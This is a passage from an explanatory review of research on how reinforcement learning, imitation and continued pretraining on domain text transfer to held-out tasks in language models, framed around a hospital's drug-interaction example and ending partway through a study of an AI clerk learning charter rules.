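| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
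| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic gave 94% of the mathematics gain that training on mathematics gave. In the other direction, the figure was 12%.

Both groups suggest that the base models had seen a lot of mathematics and science in pretraining, so training on almost anything could bring out their ability in those subjects. Logic puzzles are rarer, so the models would have to learn to solve them during reinforcement learning. The experiment with arithmetic stories, where researchers controlled the pretraining data, makes this explanation plausible. But it is still an inference, because neither group measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained.

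Difficulty could explain much of the same pattern, since a hard test can make a familiar domain look unfamiliar. The Guru team found that training on other domains readily improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but improved scores on hard tests in the same domains much less. The tests with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing.

Answer format is another possible cause. The science questions in the study by Yang and Wang's group came from GPQA, which offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored 8% to 11% before training, 20% after training on mathematics and 22% after training on logic, all worse than guessing. It may have improved only because it started giving answers that the scoring program could read, without getting better at science.

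The Guru team tried to limit this problem by training every model until its scores levelled off and repeating the experiment with the larger model, which follows instructions better. These precautions make the comparison between trained models fairer, but any trained model still has an advantage over a base model that answers in the wrong format. A more direct test of the pretraining explanation would use a base model with a public training corpus, so that researchers could count the examples from each domain and compare domains of equal difficulty.

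### When mathematics doesn't help

Other studies found less benefit from training on mathematics. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used Guru's mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models got better at mathematics, from school problems to competition problems, but their programming and science scores barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

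Differences in training may explain some of the conflict with the Guru results. Tan and colleagues used more than 50,000 problems, ordered from easy to hard. The Guru team used 3,000 and kept the version of each model with the best average across all domains, which favours models that transfer well. The Guru team also found that training on difficult problems can lower accuracy on easy tasks in other domains. When they replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but accuracy on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

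Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, report that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and harms programming. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the model works out who is lying, and in zebra puzzles it uses clues to match people with their attributes. They trained both the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

| Test | Base, before | Base, after mathematics | Instruction-tuned, before | Instruction-tuned, after mathematics |
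|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 67.5 | 64.2 | 72.9 | 67.4 |
| Knights and knaves | 17.9 | 26.4 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3 | 18.4 | 31.5 | 24.6 |

The base model's gain on zebra puzzles probably came more from learning to answer in the required form than from learning to solve the puzzles. The instruction-tuned version scored 31.5 on them before any training on mathematics, and the training lowered its score. The gain on knights and knaves is more convincing evidence of transfer because both versions improved.

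Drops in score can also depend on the starting model. The base model's programming score fell from 67.5 to 29.6 after it was trained on a single arithmetic game, while the instruction-tuned version lost only about 2 points from the same training.

In another test, Li and Pan's group trained the instruction-tuned model on knights and knaves puzzles, then tested it on mathematics, changing only the standard text around each question. Accuracy was 73.2% with the wording used in training and 1.8% with the model family's usual wording. This difference is far larger than most reported effects of transfer, so a before-and-after comparison is unreliable unless the researchers have checked that both models can handle the prompt.

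The order of training matters too. In a separate set of evaluations, Yang and Wang's group trained models on two domains in turn. A model that learned mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on the mathematics test and 40.8% on the science test, slightly better than models trained on either domain alone. With the order reversed, the scores were 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science, which is back to about chance for science.

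Earlier training can also hinder later learning. A model that learned science, then mathematics, then logic scored only 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone and 95.4% after training on a mixture of all three. On mathematics, however, the best sequence scored 84.0% and the mixture 80.4%. When a study trains a model on domains one after another, its results may therefore reflect the order as well as the domains.

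Work on images gives a similarly uneven picture. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, trained models by reinforcement learning on 600,000 examples in six categories:

- charts and text in images
- science and mathematics
- spatial reasoning and action
- knowledge and recognition
- locating, counting and searching for objects
- captions and instructions

They conclude that training on one category doesn't reliably help with the others. Training on science questions also led the model to go back over its reasoning more often, while training on searching for objects made it reflect less.

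One of their experiments comes close to holding out a domain. When the researchers left out the knowledge and recognition data, the model improved by 1.9 points on that category, compared with 1.8 points when they included it. The other five categories seem to have produced the whole gain. The gain was small in both cases, possibly because rewards can't easily teach a model new facts, such as the name of a bird. Leaving out the data also reduced the gain on charts from 8.6 to 6.4 points, so the data helped with charts more than with knowledge and recognition.

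Sarch and colleagues also compared the two methods on their broad dataset. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average score from 52.4 to 52.8, and reinforcement learning raised it to 57.2. The two methods gave different results even with a wide range of training tasks. The tests covered the same categories as the training data, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer.

### How far the results can be reconciled

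In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using the mathematics data from Huan and colleagues. They used the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and added Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that was already instruction-tuned.

The repeat experiment confirms that imitation does more harm than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning did less well than in the original. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight after reinforcement learning and four after imitation. Gemma improved on four after reinforcement learning and none after imitation. On eight tests, reinforcement learning with the same data raised one model's score and lowered the other's. The models differ in both family and amount of prior training, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

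It also changes how to interpret the earlier planning result. On ACPBench, the same base model scored 54.3 here and 10.7 in the original study. The scores after reinforcement learning were almost equal, at 66.1 and 65.4, so most of the original 55-point gain, which had dominated the transferability index, seems to come from how the researchers tested the base model.

Cheng and Huang's group explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the language model favor strategies that earn rewards in training, including on new questions that it represents similarly to the training questions. The strategies that remain are used in the same proportions relative to one another as in the base model.

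Suppose the hospital's model answers questions about drug interactions in three ways. It compares every pair of drugs 20% of the time, looks only for notorious drugs 30% of the time, and merely lists the drugs 50% of the time. Only the first strategy works. If training on other tasks eliminates the third strategy and keeps the first two in the same proportion, the model will compare pairs 40% of the time (20 ÷ 50). If training instead eliminates the first, the model will never compare pairs. The same training method can therefore help or harm performance on a new task.

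Imitation is riskier in this account because it strengthens only the strategies the demonstrator used, even if others would have worked. Its effect on a new task then depends on how well those strategies suit the task. This may be why imitating a Qwen model harmed Gemma's performance more than Qwen's.

The proofs assume that the model's representations stay fixed and that the training questions have nothing in common, so they simplify real training. They are also easier to use for explaining results than for predicting them, since nobody can list a large model's strategies in advance. However, there is some direct evidence from a set of 240 questions, where the average number of distinct methods in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning.

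About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These methods may not be new, because a method the base model uses 3% of the time would be absent from all 16 attempts about 61% of the time.

The same issue affects coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's success on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but lowered its coverage over 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%. The competition has 30 problems, so the drop is two problems. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, coverage rose from 34% to 51%, even though the training contained only mathematics.

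The BoxNet result may not show a new ability, even though it looks like one. If a model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, it has a 19% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises the rate to once in 500, the chance rises to 87% without the model learning any new method. The hospital's plan to give its base model 100 attempts at each note has the same limitation. A success would show that the model has the ability, but the model could have it and still fail all 100 times.

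The form of the answers may also explain much of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning. After imitation, both models scored zero on two of the tests, which suggests unreadable answers more than lost knowledge. On two other tests, HEAD-QA (medical exams) and MC-TACO (common sense about time), the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. The two methods differed by less than 5 points on these tests, and imitation was slightly ahead on one of them. Two tests are too few to be conclusive, but the results fit the earlier evidence that fine-tuning often hides an ability before it destroys it.

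The two methods differed in more than their training signal. Imitation used a learning rate 50 times that of reinforcement learning, which could itself cause more forgetting, and it improved Qwen's mathematics much more. A fairer test would compare the models after equal gains in mathematics.

Each column of the table shows how a model's scores changed from its own starting point on the same tests. All the results come from this one study. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

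| Tested on | Qwen, imitation on maths | Qwen, RL on maths | Qwen, RL on maths and code | Gemma, imitation on maths | Gemma, RL on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | +48.7 | +18.8 | +31.9 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −10.6 | +5.9 | +7.3 | −21.6 | +0.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | +13.7 | +4.9 | +7.3 | −5.3 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +7.5 | +11.8 | +17.8 | −19.7 | −4.3 |
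| Medical exams (HEAD-QA) | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.9 | −0.5 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +16.7 | +13.5 | +21.7 | −9.1 | −8.4 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −26.8 | −8.2 | −10.3 | −34.0 | +9.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | −10.2 | +41.8 | +49.3 | −50.7 | +26.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −44.2 | −6.6 | −9.5 | −45.4 | −1.2 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | −49.5 | −7.7 | −3.4 | −28.2 | −1.2 |

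## Continued pretraining on domain text

Rewards and demonstrations teach a model how to respond, but it doesn't learn much pharmacology from either. If the hospital's model doesn't know which drugs interact, the hospital can try continued pretraining on textbooks, drug leaflets and old notes.

Domain text may teach a model concepts as well as facts. A model can better predict the next word in a chapter about warfarin if it represents blood clotting, doses and the drugs that change warfarin's effect. Many clinical tasks rely on these concepts. If a model has already learned them, fine-tuning on a few tasks may be enough to make them useful for others. Ge and colleagues' theorem supports this for a simplified learner, provided the concepts appear clearly in the text.

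### Four copies of one model

To test the idea, the hospital would need four copies of its base model. It would train two of them on pharmacology text, then fine-tune one copy from each pair on summaries and drug names. It would test all four on flagging interactions, which the fine-tuning data leaves out. The scores might look like this:

| | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on summaries and drug names |
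|---|---|---|
| **No extra text** | 40 | 46 |
| **Pharmacology text first** | 48 | 60 |

In this example, fine-tuning adds 6 points without the text and 12 points with it. The difference measures how much further the same narrow fine-tuning reaches:

> extra transfer = (60 − 48) − (46 − 40) = 6

If the last copy had scored 54, the extra transfer would have been 0. The text would still have added 8 points, but it would not have made the fine-tuning more useful for new tasks. Training a fifth copy on the same amount of ordinary text before fine-tuning would show whether the effect depends on the pharmacology content or whether any additional training would produce it.

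Researchers rarely run the whole experiment. Most compare only the two fine-tuned copies and test them on the tasks in the fine-tuning data. These results can show that domain text makes a task easier to learn, but not that it helps with a task the model was not trained on.

### Gains on tasks in the fine-tuning data

The best-known early study is *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), by Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a general model of that period, on text from four domains: biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews. They called this domain-adaptive pretraining, and used "task-adaptive pretraining" for training on the unlabelled text of a task's own dataset. They then fine-tuned the model on eight classification tasks from the four domains. Domain-adaptive pretraining improved the results, whether a task had many labelled examples or few.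 Text from an unrelated domain was usually less helpful and often harmful. Because the model was fine-tuned on labelled data for every task, the study measured how well it learned those tasks and did not test transfer to new ones.

Recent gains of this kind have been smaller. In *LitBench*, Varvarigos, Bui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on tasks about research papers, such as writing titles, completing abstracts and predicting citations. They did this separately for biology, quantum physics and robotics, with and without first training the model on the full text of papers from the field. The extra pretraining changed 29 of 30 scores by less than 2 points. The other score, for choosing which paper a biology paper cites, rose from 56.4% to 62.5%. They concluded that the extra pretraining wasn't worthwhile.

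One task was to say whether one paper cites another. The training data had equal numbers of cited and uncited pairs, so if the test data did too, guessing would score 50%. The fine-tuned biology model scored 51.8% without the extra text and 53.7% with it. The model could hardly do the task either way, and any knowledge of the field's literature it gained from the extra text made little difference.

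The extra text may also have been partly redundant, because the fine-tuning examples already contained titles, abstracts and introductions from the same field. To test this, Varvarigos and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on papers from random fields. On choosing citations, the copy fine-tuned on the right field scored 5 to 9 points higher than the one fine-tuned on random fields, while continued pretraining added about 1 point or less in quantum physics and robotics. A hospital that fine-tunes on thousands of its own notes is already training on domain text, so continued pretraining on an archive of similar notes may add little.

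### Which text to use

A larger or broader collection of domain text doesn't always give better results. In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) adapted a 150-million-parameter model to climate text from three sources: 1.28 billion tokens of academic and news text, about 5 billion tokens of web pages, and 0.14 billion tokens written by another language model. They fine-tuned each version separately on nine tasks. Training had two stages, with a falling learning rate in the second, and they tested the models after each stage.

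| Text used | Average after stage 1 | Average after stage 2 | Finding commitments, after stage 2 | Judging specificity, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 75.3 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Academic and synthetic | 74.8 | 74.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| Academic and web | 74.3 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| All three | 74.0 | 74.6 | 59.5 | 71.5 |

The starting model averaged 73.5. After the first stage, the models trained on broader mixtures all did worse than the one trained only on academic text, but after the second stage the averages were almost the same. Scores on individual tasks differed more. The final model trained on all three sources was 9 points worse than the academic-only model at finding companies' climate commitments, and 4 points better at judging how specific a claim was.

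Yu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times to check that such differences weren't noise for the synthetic text. Adding the synthetic text to the academic text made the models worse at finding commitments after both stages. It helped with specificity only after the second stage, and with sorting text by the categories of a climate disclosure framework only after the first. Its effect therefore depended on the training schedule as well as the task.

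Adapting a separate model to each source and averaging the weights gave the best average score, 76.3. Its lead of 1.7 points over training on all three sources together comes entirely from two of the nine tasks, and scores on one of those two varied by about 5 points between runs. Averaging the weights may still be worth trying, since it removes the need to find the right mixture of sources in advance.

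The similarity between the text and the task's inputs also matters. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, trained versions of BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, on seven collections of text, from film reviews to medical abstracts. They tested each version on nine classification tasks without fine-tuning it, by fitting a simple classifier to its fixed representations with 100 to 1,000 labelled examples.

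Their simplest measure of similarity is the share of word sequences in the task's texts that also occur in the pretraining text:

> coverage = (distinct sequences found in both) ÷ (distinct sequences in the task's texts)

If the hospital's notes contain 1,000 distinct sequences and a textbook contains 600 of them, the textbook's coverage of the notes is 0.6. The benefit of the extra text had a rank correlation of 0.74 with coverage and 0.55 with how well natural clusters of texts matched the task's labels. Text from a different domain sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

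However, coverage doesn't depend on what the model has to do with its inputs. Summarising notes and flagging drug interactions in them use the same notes, so any collection of text has the same coverage for both tasks. By this measure, the hospital's archive would score higher than a pharmacology textbook, even if the archive hardly ever explained an interaction. Coverage may help in choosing text that resembles the inputs, but the hospital would have to judge separately whether the text contains the missing concept.

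### The Italian medical study

In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing transfer, because they kept six datasets out of training. They adapted six small models to Italian medical text. The continued pretraining used about 400 million words of text, including nearly 2 million emergency department records, drug instructions, medical theses and scientific publications. The fine-tuning data covered 14 subtasks of five kinds: finding medical terms, linking tests to their results, filling in forms, answering exam questions, and identifying the parts of an argument.

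The table gives the average across the five kinds of task, on datasets that were in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 55.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 49.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 61.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 63.9 | 57.9 |

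Continued pretraining made five of the six models worse, and the improvement in the sixth, the instruction-tuned Gemma model, is doubtful. That model got much better at linking tests to results (24.0 to 47.2) and better at exam questions, but worse at the other three kinds of task. If each of the 14 subtasks counts equally, its average falls from 60.1 to 58.0.

The training settings may explain the worse results. Ferrazzi and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best next-word predictions on medical text, but a learning rate that works well for prediction can still damage abilities the later tasks need. Loss of instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the base models, which had no instruction tuning, also got worse. The result is stronger evidence against this training procedure than against the usefulness of medical text.

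On the six held-out datasets, the researchers tested only the best version of each model family, which was the one with continued pretraining for Gemma and the one without it for Llama and Qwen. They compared each with the same model before any adaptation, giving the unadapted model four worked examples in the prompt and using software to force its answers into the right format. The table shows the change in points.

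| Held-out dataset | Gemma (extra text) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar medical terms in other notes | +27.1 | +26.1 | +21.0 |
| Diseases, defined slightly differently | +11.8 | +27.0 | +29.0 |
| Cognitive symptoms, a new type of term | +3.4 | +18.9 | +9.9 |
| Medical specialty admission tests | 0.0 | +2.0 | −12.4 |
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | −1.4 | −1.7 | −9.1 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | +0.3 | −0.4 | −2.2 |

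Average gains were 4 to 12 points, compared with 27 to 42 on the datasets used for fine-tuning. All of the average gain came from finding terms. Scores on exam questions hardly improved for any model, although the fine-tuning data included such questions and the Gemma model had also trained on a large amount of medical text.

The cognitive symptoms row is the closest to a new task, and the model trained on extra text gained the least there. This is weak evidence against the extra text because the three models also differ in other ways. Isolating the effect of the text would have required testing each model family on these datasets with and without continued pretraining. The researchers had already trained the necessary models, so this would have taken little extra work.

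### Medical models against their base models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared published medical models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt separately for each model, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make the general one look worse than it is. On medical questions with a few worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models were significantly better than their general counterparts in only about 12% of comparisons. About half were statistical ties, and in the rest the medical models were worse.

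These models went through different mixtures of continued pretraining and fine-tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the domain text. Medical exam questions are also common on the web, so general models have less to gain from extra medical text. A benefit might be easier to find on hospital notes, because most of these are private. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a model with "Med" in its name is better than the general model it was built from, and it can compare the two on its own notes in an afternoon.

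In the Italian study, Google's MedGemma 27B averaged 53.8 and the general model Qwen3 32B averaged 54.7, both with four examples in the prompt. A hospital can use these scores to choose between the two models for those tasks, but finding out whether medical training helped MedGemma would require testing the Gemma model it came from.

### Better concepts that made no difference later

Fine-tuning may also erase differences that earlier training created. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to predict concepts as well as words. They defined a concept as a set of words that could fill the same place in a sentence. In "this sticker can be placed here", "attached" and "put" would do as well as "placed". Ordinary training rewards only the word that actually came next. Theirs also rewards the total probability of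 the set:

> concept loss = −log(sum of the probabilities of all words in the set)

Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, and "attached" and "put" 0.15 each. The ordinary loss is −log(0.2), or about 1.61, while the concept loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. Training on the concept loss therefore puts less pressure on the model to favour one synonym over another.

After training on only about 2 million tokens of general web text, each model's internal representations agreed better with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. As a control, the researchers trained other copies with random words in place of the synonyms, which made those copies much worse. They then gave all the copies the same contrastive fine-tuning, which teaches a model to represent related sentences alike and unrelated ones differently. The table shows the correlations with human ratings for Qwen3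 1.7B, multiplied by 100.

| First phase of training | Before fine-tuning | After identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 79.64 |
| Ordinary next-word training | 44.19 | 80.05 |
| Concept training | 48.49 | 79.77 |
| Random words as synonyms | 18.94 | 79.90 |

The copy with deliberately corrupted training finished level with the copy trained on real concepts. Across all nine models, copies of the same model had differed by as much as 30 points before fine-tuning, and by at most 0.86 points afterwards. (These figures are for one of two web collections. With the other, the largest remaining difference was 1.73 points.)

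The fine-tuning trained the model directly on sentence similarity, so it could easily have outweighed the effect of a small first phase. But Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani also ran 15 tests of sorting, grouping and ranking texts, which are less similar to the fine-tuning task. Differences of up to 18 points shrank to at most 1.16.

These concepts were everyday synonyms, most of which the models presumably knew already. Learning how warfarin works is different, because pharmacology text can contain information that no amount of fine-tuning on summaries would supply. The researchers also measured only final scores, so one copy may have learned faster than another. Still, the result makes it risky to judge continued pretraining by the quality of a model's representations before fine-tuning. The hospital would learn more by comparing models after fine-tuning, on the task the pharmacist needs.

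### Text that a model stores but can't use

A model may learn a textbook almost word for word and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* by training small models on biographies of invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies the models had also seen.

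When each person had a single biography in one fixed wording, the models could recite it but failed on most of the questions, even after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning enabled them to answer most questions correctly only when the earlier text had included several biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order.

Next-word training may explain this. If biographies always give a person's birthday, then their city, then their employer, the model can learn to predict the employer from everything that comes before it. A question that gives only the name lacks most of those cues. When the biographies vary, the name is the only cue that is always there, so the model learns to connect the facts to it. Allen-Zhu and Li found support for this with probes, which recovered a person's details from the model's representation of the name much more reliably after varied training.

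For the hospital, this means ten different accounts of how warfarin and aspirin interact may help more than ten passes over the same chapter. It may also explain why fine-tuning sometimes fails after continued pretraining. The model may store the information in a form that it can't use even after practice on other tasks, much as Park's model learned distances to new cities but couldn't place them on its map.

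*On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) compares fine-tuning a model on facts about invented things with putting the same facts in its prompt. The tests required simple inferences, such as reversing a relation or combining two statements. Models generally did better when the facts were in the prompt. Much of the gap closed when the fine-tuning data also included inferences that a model had drawn from those facts.

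The pharmacist could therefore skip continued pretraining and put the relevant pages of a drug reference in the prompt along with the note. This takes no training and is easy to update when the reference changes, but it works only if a person or search system can find the right pages first. Any test of continued pretraining should include this method as a comparison, because a hospital would have little reason to train a model on a textbook if supplying a page of it worked as well.

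### What plain text does to a chat model

Most hospitals would start from an instruction-tuned model, and training one on raw text can damage its ability to follow instructions. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, trained two such models on collections of documents, asked them questions about those documents, and scored the answers by overlap with reference answers. On a collection of news articles, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 34.71 to 0.2 after plain next-word training on the articles.

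Even a wrong answer in ordinary English would usually share enough words with the reference to score higher, so the model had probably stopped giving proper answers. The score can't show whether the model had learned anything from the articles.

Zhang, Mai and Flek tried plain training in eight settings, combining two models, two collections, and either all weights or the small added set that LoRA trains. Five of the eight scores rose, two fell by less than half a point, and only one collapsed. When the Llama model that collapsed was trained on the same articles with LoRA instead, its score rose to 37.19. They ran each experiment once, so the small changes may be noise, but a hospital with a chat model has a good reason to try LoRA first.

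The paper's remedy was to turn the raw text into requests and replies. In one version, the user's message contains a sentence with a missing phrase, which the model supplies. In another, the model lists who did what to whom in a sentence, or writes a sentence from such a list. When all weights were trained, these formats avoided the collapse and brought the Llama model to between 35.47 and 36.83 on the news articles, only slightly above where it started.

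Another remedy, which they attribute to Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), is to train the base model on the text and then add back the effect of instruction tuning:

> adapted chat model = base model trained on the text + (original chat model − original base model)

Here each model stands for its list of weights, so the bracket is the change that instruction tuning made to them. The method needs the base model's weights, which some developers don't release.

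### Turning the text into tasks

A more ambitious approach is to generate whole tasks from the domain text. In *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Bonito to do this. They rearranged existing datasets of passages, questions and answers into 1.65 million training examples, each with a passage and a type of task as the input and a complete task with its answer as the output. Once trained, Bonito could write a yes-or-no question about a page from a medical journal, along with the answer.

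The researchers used seven datasets, including biomedical abstracts, privacy policies and contracts. They adapted models to each dataset's unlabelled text either by next-word training or by fine-tuning on Bonito's tasks. The table shows average scores on the real tasks.

| Model | Before | After next-word training | After generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 27.6 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
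| Llama 2 7B, base | 23.4 | 28.1 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B, public instruction-tuned version | 36.1 | 38.7 | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned by the researchers | 52.8 | 52.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned by the researchers | 42.4 | 38.2 | 63.1 |

Next-word training helped the base models a little and had mixed effects on the instruction-tuned ones. Training on generated tasks helped every model a great deal. However, the researchers used Bonito to generate the same type of task that the test used, so the larger gains don't establish that the models learned the domain text.

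Nayak and colleagues looked into this by training models first on the right type of task with general text, then on tasks generated from the domain text. The first stage raised base Mistral's score from 27.6 to 67.5. The second raised it to 68.4, or to 70.0 when a version of Bonito specialised in those task types generated the tasks. The first stage, which used no text from the target datasets, therefore produced about 94% of the larger total gain (39.9 of 42.4 points).

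The one notable exception to the average was questions about biomedical abstracts, where the best set of domain tasks raised the score from 36.7 to 49.3. The medical text may have caused this gain, but the dataset was also one of the two largest, with more than 200,000 passages, so the model trained on much more data from it than from most of the others.

The tests also depended little on stored knowledge, because each question came with the passage needed to answer it. They were more like asking the hospital's model about a note it has been given than asking it which drugs interact. The quality of Bonito's answers is another concern. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a sample of Bonito's questions, the two models' answers agreed on only 71% to 76% of them. For some biomedical passages that didn't contain the answer, GPT-4o's response noted this, while Bonito answered yes or no. A hospital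 would not want its model to learn to answer when the information is missing.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, applied the idea to pretraining itself. They collected about 18 million questions and requests written by people, and replaced specific details with blanks to make templates. A search model matches each document with templates that could plausibly be answered from its text. A second model fills in the blanks and takes the answer from the document, with at least 80% of the answer copied directly. A third model discards poor results. This produced more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers.

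They then trained models from scratch on either the original documents or the same number of tokens of these pairs. The models trained on pairs gave better responses on three benchmarks meant to reflect human judgements of quality. Because the token counts were equal, the amount of training text can't explain the difference.

Several other explanations for the improvement remain possible. The question-and-answer pairs leave out page headers and other low-value text, so more of the training goes to useful passages. They also have the same form as the benchmarks, in which a model responds to a request. And the models that wrote and filtered the pairs had learned from larger models what a good question and answer look like. Patel and colleagues present most of this as an advantage, and it is one for someone building an assistant. But the improvement can't be credited to unlabelled text, because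 the procedure adds labels to the text.

The hospital's experiment would have the same problem. If the hospital used a pharmacology textbook to generate thousands of questions about which drugs interact, its model might become very good at the pharmacist's task. That would be useful, but identifying interactions would no longer be a held-out task, so the result wouldn't show whether the text had helped the model with new tasks.

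In a fairer test, the hospital would generate other kinds of task from the pharmacology textbook, such as defining terms, explaining how a drug works and putting the steps of a treatment in order, and train one copy of the model on them. It would train a second copy on the same number of each kind of task from an unrelated textbook, perhaps on geology. Both copies would then get the same fine-tuning on summaries and drug names. Both would have practised the same operations, so if the pharmacology copy were clearly better at flagging interactions, that would be good evidence that the content of the textbook had helped with the new task. The hospital would have to remove any generated question about two drugs together, because otherwise the pharmacology copy would already have practised the task being tested.

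## Reading about rules before practising them

Training one model on a pharmacology textbook and another on a geology textbook, then giving both the same fine-tuning, would show whether a model can use what it learned from text on a task that fine-tuning left out. Researchers have run a similar test with invented rules. They train a model on documents that describe a whole set of rules, fine-tune it on examples of only some of them, and test it on the rest. A control model gets the same fine-tuning after training on unrelated text. Training on the documents is ordinary next-word prediction, as in continued pretraining on domain text.

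Having a model read about the rules before practising them tests concept sharing directly, because the documents present the rules as parts of one rulebook. If the model represents them that way, practising some of the rules should help it apply the others. If it represents each rule separately, practice should help only with the rules it covers.

### From description to behaviour

Such a test makes sense only if a model can act on a description at all. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked it, in English, how Pangolin would reply to a simple question. When each description had only one wording, accuracy was about zero. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the model clearly outperformed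 one that had not been fine-tuned, which scored 2%, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also needed varied wording before they could answer questions about the biographies they had stored.

Descriptions can also add to what a model learns from examples. In *Tell, don't show* (2023), a model learned from examples to refuse questions about body parts and answer questions about objects. Adding descriptions systematically changed how it responded to questions about body parts and objects missing from the examples.

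*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that training a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots made it easier to train the model later to behave like one of them, Axolotl, which replies with words that begin with vowels. During this later training, the model identified itself as the other chatbots much less often, but there was no such decline for Axolotl. The model seems to have matched the examples to Axolotl's description. Training on a behaviour can also change how a model describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options later described themselves as risky.

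### A charter with seven clauses

In September 2026, Baines and colleagues tested a whole set of rules in their fictional shipping world. An AI clerk receives a list of trading runs and must choose a crew for each. Three clauses of a charter determine which crews qualify, and four more break ties in a fixed order. Each crew also quotes a price, but under the charter, price doesn't affect the choice.

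| Clause | Purpose | In the fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at least equals the run's difficulty | Qualification | Practised |
| Fewer than three runs this week | Qualification | Only read about |
| Holds any specialty the run requires | Qualification | Practised |
| Fewer runs this year | Tie-break 1 | Practised |
| More days since the last run | Tie-break 2 | Practised |
| More deferrals this quarter | Tie-break 3 | Only read about |
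| Lower registry rank | Tie-break 4 | Practised |

The researchers had language models write memos, incident reports, news articles and other documents about clerks who follow the charter, covering all seven clauses. They trained several base models on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of general text. The largest were Gemma 3 27B and the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, each trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. Control models were trained only on general text. The researchers then gave every model a short round of instruction tuning and fine-tuned it on 8,192 crew assignments. The five practised clauses were enough to get every assignment right.

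After fine-tuning, the control models followed the practised clauses almost perfectly, so the documents made little difference there. On the two unpractised clauses, the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma.

If direct practice would have brought these clauses to about 98%, the level of the practised ones, reading gave about 0.43 of the benefit of practice in GLM and 0.15 in Gemma. That isn't much for a change this small. The models had already practised comparing crews by days since their last run. Comparing them by deferrals is the same operation on another number in the prompt, so the models mostly had to learn that this number mattered too. Flagging drug interactions after practising only summaries would be a much bigger step.

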